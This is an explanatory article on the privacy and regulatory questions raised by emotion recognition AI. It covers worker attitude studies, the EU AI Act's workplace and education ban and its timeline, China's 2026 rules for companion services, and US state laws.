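Callers had agreed to be recorded, but not to have their emotions guessed. Even if people decline to describe their feelings, their tone of voice can be analysed whenever they speak on the phone. If a company stores "angry" beside a customer's name, another department could later use it for a different purpose, such as deciding on a loan.

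Emotion labels can invade privacy even when they are unreliable, just as a rumour that a colleague drinks is an intrusion whether or not it is true. More accurate labelling puts fewer false statements on people's records but exposes more feelings that they may have wanted to hide.

*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) argues that most work on the ethics of emotion recognition covers who protects the data and where companies may use the technology, but not who has the final say about what a person feels. MindMirror gives office workers the final say by letting them replace the label. A bank's customer would have a harder time changing one. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but the bank could answer that its record is accurate because the software did calculate "angry".

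### How people feel about being analysed

Much of the research on attitudes to emotion recognition comes from Nazanin Andalibi's group at the University of Michigan. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers, who saw the technology as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers proposed an individual right to "emotional privacy".

*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults about emotion AI at work. Some could imagine benefits, such as an employer noticing that someone was struggling, but the risks they named outweighed the benefits. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024), 51% raised privacy concerns, 36% feared that employers would trust wrong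 labels, and 33% feared unfair decisions about their jobs. One person expected that knowing they were being analysed would itself harm their mental health.

Corvite and colleagues concluded that some of these harms would remain even if the labels were accurate and unbiased. A manager who correctly learns that an employee is unhappy may still hold it against them.

The discomfort extends beyond work. A later survey by Andalibi and a colleague examined attitudes across several settings, and University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI* described the discomfort as grounds for strong regulation of emotion data. But these studies record opinions, and many participants were imagining a system they had never knowingly used. A car that notices their frustration might bother people less than they expect, or more once it has embarrassed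 them.

### Putting on a face for the software

Workers in these studies expected to adjust the emotions they showed. Sociologists use the term *emotional labour* for managing one's feelings or expressions because a job requires it, as when a flight attendant smiles at a rude passenger. Roemmich and colleagues suggest that emotion recognition could enforce such demands, and that workers may also use emotional labour to keep their real feelings private. Andalibi's *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025) describes workers seeking favourable judgements from the system, and argues that the technology often worsens the problems it is supposed to solve. Ifländer and colleagues add that people who police themselves for long enough may become estranged from their own feelings.

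None of this work measured faces or voices before and after monitoring began, so it can't show how much people change. Even a moderate change would affect accuracy. Suppose a call centre's software checks 1,000 calls, and the agent is irritated in 100 of them. The software flags 60% of those calls and 10% of the rest, which makes 60 correct flags and 90 false ones, so 40% of its flags are correct. If half of the agents it would have caught learn to hide their irritation, 30 correct flags and 90 false ones remain, and only 25% are correct.

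People can't consent to emotion recognition they don't know about, but once they know, they may change the signals the software relies on. A company that wants spontaneous expressions therefore has a motive to say as little about it as possible.

### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not require that these data can identify the person, so a pulse reading can qualify even if nobody could recognise the wearer from it.

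The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these terms. Biometric data can come from faces, voices, gait, heartbeats, eye movements and typing patterns. Software performs emotion recognition if it concludes that a newsreader is happy, but not if it only counts how often the newsreader smiles. Calling anger an "attitude" does not exempt a system from the rules.

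Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, because the Act treats them as physical states. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

### The ban in workplaces and schools

The Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The reasons given in its preamble are that the scientific basis for such systems is doubtful, with limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, and that employees and students are in a weak position to refuse. Those three qualities are among the criteria that Barrett and colleagues used.

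The European Commission interprets the ban broadly, counting shops, cars and home offices as workplaces and including job applicants as well as staff. A call centre may track its customers' anger, for example to help agents cope, but not its agents' anger. A company may not monitor the emotional tone of its video meetings, even to prevent conflict. It may use emotion recognition to train staff only if the results are not shared with the people who decide on pay and promotion.

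The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapy with a certified medical device, and software for detecting burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer could therefore measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not use the data to judge that person's performance.

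A weakness of the ban is that its text does not mention biometric data. The Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data, to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act. On this reading, a manager may not analyse employees' faces for signs of unhappiness but may have software search their emails for it. A court that followed the literal text could find both illegal. Data protection law applies to the emails either way.

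### Rules for everywhere else

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act doesn't ban all emotion recognition. Outside work and education, the Act classes it as high-risk, so the developer must manage risks, test accuracy, document the system and allow for human oversight, among other things.

Whoever runs the system must also inform the people exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations. This duty does not include asking for consent, but the GDPR may still require it, as the Hungarian authority thought it did in Budapest Bank's case.

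The Act has two other bans relevant to emotional manipulation, one on AI that uses hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques and one on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system that led someone to buy an unwanted jar of face cream would probably not cause enough harm to be banned, but a gambling app that drew someone into debt might.

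The list of vulnerabilities also has only three entries: age, disability, and a person's social or economic situation. A 13-year-old who has just deleted a selfie is covered because of her age. An adult who is lonely at midnight doesn't clearly fit any of the three, so a case involving that adult would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

The Commission confirms that the ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover advertising that adapts to customers' emotions, but says the two bans on manipulation may apply.

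### Which dates apply now

The Act's workplace ban took effect six months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though some articles, including Andalibi's in Interactions, give the earlier date for the ban. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

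| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, manipulation, and exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition elsewhere | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The duty to inform people wasn't postponed. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the transparency duties generally apply from August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the exception is the labelling of AI-generated content by systems that were already on the market.

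The new timetable gives developers a strong reason to release systems before December 2027. A private company's system that is on the market before then has to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design later changes significantly. An emotion recogniser sold in November 2027 and not significantly changed could stay outside those requirements indefinitely. The bans apply to systems regardless of when they were released, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

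### Hard cases

The following table applies the definition, as the Commission interprets it, to systems like those in the studies.

| System | Emotion recognition? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom robot that estimates children's feelings from their faces | yes | banned |
| The same robot, bought by a family | yes | legal, high-risk |
| Car that detects drowsiness | no | other vehicle rules apply |
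| Car that detects anger from the driver's voice | yes | high-risk; banned for professional drivers unless needed for safety |
| Music service that infers a mood from typing rhythm | yes | high-risk |
| Music service that matches songs to typing rhythm without naming a mood | probably not | no emotion recognition rules |
| Chatbot that infers feelings from written messages | no | manipulation bans still apply |

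Tega, a classroom robot, estimated preschoolers' valence and engagement from their faces and adapted its behaviour. The European Commission says that schools may not use AI to infer students' interest and attention, and it sets no minimum age. The EU AI Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, so a university could probably still run such a trial, but a company couldn't sell the robot to schools. Schools may lose little from the ban, because a robot that chose books by tracking each child's vocabulary, as Park and colleagues' robot partly did, would remain legal.

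The Commission also gives the example of a language-learning app that uses emotion recognition. A student may choose to use it at home, but a school may not require it. AutoTutor, which combined conversation with posture and facial expression, would face the same limit unless its developers removed the camera and the posture sensor.

The legal definition of emotion recognition covers anger detectors in cars but not drowsiness warnings. A lorry driver's cab is a workplace, so an anger detector there would be allowed only under the safety exception, and the employer would have to show that no less intrusive measure would work. This would be difficult because the evidence on how to help angry drivers is mixed.

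The legal definition of emotion recognition depends on a system's purpose. Yousefian Jazi and colleagues' music recommender, which uses typing rhythm, never estimated an emotion, so it probably falls outside the definition despite the paper's title, *An emotion-aware music recommender system*. A company could therefore avoid the rules by removing the emotion label from its system and keeping the rest. A system that learns to exploit sad people without representing sadness would also fall outside the rules. The two manipulation bans would still apply, because they do not depend on emotion recognition.

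The EU AI Act places fewer restrictions on a chatbot that infers loneliness from a diary entry than on a camera that infers sadness from a frown, because written words aren't biometric data. This difference is hard to justify by how much text and biometric data reveal, since words were a better guide than voice to the valence that observers perceived in El-Tawil and colleagues' unscripted monologues. Facebook's analysis of young people's posts and contacts, which it shared with an advertiser, would probably also fall outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition.

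Voice assistants are harder to classify. One that analyses only a transcript of the user's speech resembles the text-only chatbot, while one that labels tone of voice is an emotion recognition system. A model that processes sound directly and speaks more gently when the user's voice trembles may never label the emotion, so regulators would have to decide whether inferring emotion is one of its purposes.

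### Microsoft's withdrawal

Companies can also limit emotion recognition voluntarily. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its general face-analysis service would stop inferring emotional states. New customers could no longer get access, and existing customers had until June 2023 to stop using the feature. The company cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. It kept emotion inference for some accessibility uses, including an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

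When Microsoft dropped its emotion recognition feature in 2022, before the AI Act existed, it gave much the same reasons as EU lawmakers. One company's decision to drop such a feature has less effect now, because developers can get emotion labels from a general-purpose model, as Hong and colleagues did for their apologising robot. Under the AI Act, a business that turns a general-purpose model into an emotion recogniser takes on the duties of a provider.

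### China's rules for companion services

In late December 2025, China published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI, which communicates like a person and engages users emotionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called them a significant expansion of China's AI governance, which had concentrated on controlling online content. The EU had restricted emotion recognition, but the Chinese draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become on the service. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* describes an article under which providers would have to be able to identify a user's state and intervene if they detected extreme emotion or signs of addiction.

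The final Interim Measures, which five Chinese government agencies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They cover services to the Chinese public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education unless these involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins considers the measures unlikely to apply to providers based abroad (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

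City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, shows that the explicit duty to assess emotions has gone. But several of the remaining duties start when a provider "discovers" something about a user:

- If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the provider must promptly generate calming content and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact.
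- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that AI is generating the conversation.

Providers will probably build detectors for emotional distress. The Measures require them to identify safety risks promptly, and the safety assessment that large services must submit covers how they recognise users in extreme situations. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, summarised the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. One could argue that a provider that never looked for distress would have no duty to act because it would discover nothing, but the requirement to identify risks weakens that argument.

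The Measures also address several problems found in research on chatbots. Providers may not set out to replace users' social lives or make them addicted, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop without prolonging the conversation to keep them. De Freitas and colleagues found that five of six companion apps replied to goodbyes in ways this rule would forbid.

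The highest fine under the Measures is a modest 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that harm someone's life or health, though larger fines may apply under other Chinese laws. Providers can also be ordered to stop offering the service, which is a stronger threat than the fine.

### Protection that depends on surveillance

Under China's rules, protecting people can require inferences that privacy law restricts. To warn someone who is becoming dependent, a provider has to monitor their use, and to contact the family of someone in danger, it has to recognise the danger in private conversations. The Measures also require providers to protect users' privacy, but don't explain how to resolve conflicts between these duties. Providers generally can't pass conversations to third parties without the user's clear agreement, and can't train models on sensitive conversations without separate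 consent. Users can delete their chat history.

Some protections need no inference at all.

| Duty in the Chinese Measures | Does the provider need to estimate the user's state? |
|---|---|
| Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | no, only a timer |
| Stopping when the user asks to leave | no |
| No virtual partners for minors | no, but it needs their age |
| Reminder for users who depend on the service too much | yes, perhaps from usage records |
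| Calming reply to extreme emotion | yes |
| Contacting a guardian or emergency contact | yes, though the user may state the danger outright |

Duties that require an estimate of a user's state are also harder to meet when that state is rare, because most alerts may be false. Suppose a companion app has a million users and 1,000 of them are in a crisis on a given day. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 7% of its alerts would be right. Asking the wrongly flagged users a gentle question would do little harm, but phoning their families could do a great deal, especially to young people whose families don't know what they discuss with the app. The Measures reflect this difference by providing for a calming reply to strong emotion but reserving outside contact for clear signs of serious danger.

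The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures identify vulnerable groups too crudely and should also consider users' mental condition. This would protect adults with severe depression, whom age limits don't cover. But unless users volunteered the information, providers would have to infer who is mentally ill, which is among the most sensitive inferences a company could make and store.

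Data protection law creates the same conflict for European providers. The AI Act's emotion recognition rules don't stop a text-only chatbot from looking for signs of suicidal thoughts. But the GDPR gives special protection to health data, which can include data about mental health, so a provider would usually need the user's explicit consent or another specific legal ground. A service could ask users at registration whether it may watch for signs of crisis and whom it should contact. Users who refused would go without this protection, and they might include some of the people most at risk.

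### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. Andalibi has called for national regulation of emotion recognition and emotion data, and the law and policy journal Just Security has published an argument for federal action on the risks of AI companions.

State laws differ in what they restrict. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to obtain written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's facial geometry. A company with consent could still use that data to infer the person's mood. In August 2025, Illinois also barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states.

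Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a procedure for detecting and responding to users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to refer such users to crisis services and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

The Illinois therapy law and the New York and California laws conflict less than they seem to, because Illinois bans software from working out what a client feels, while the other two states focus on what a user expresses. A chatbot can respond to "I want to die" without estimating how good or bad the user feels, although it would miss people who never write this.
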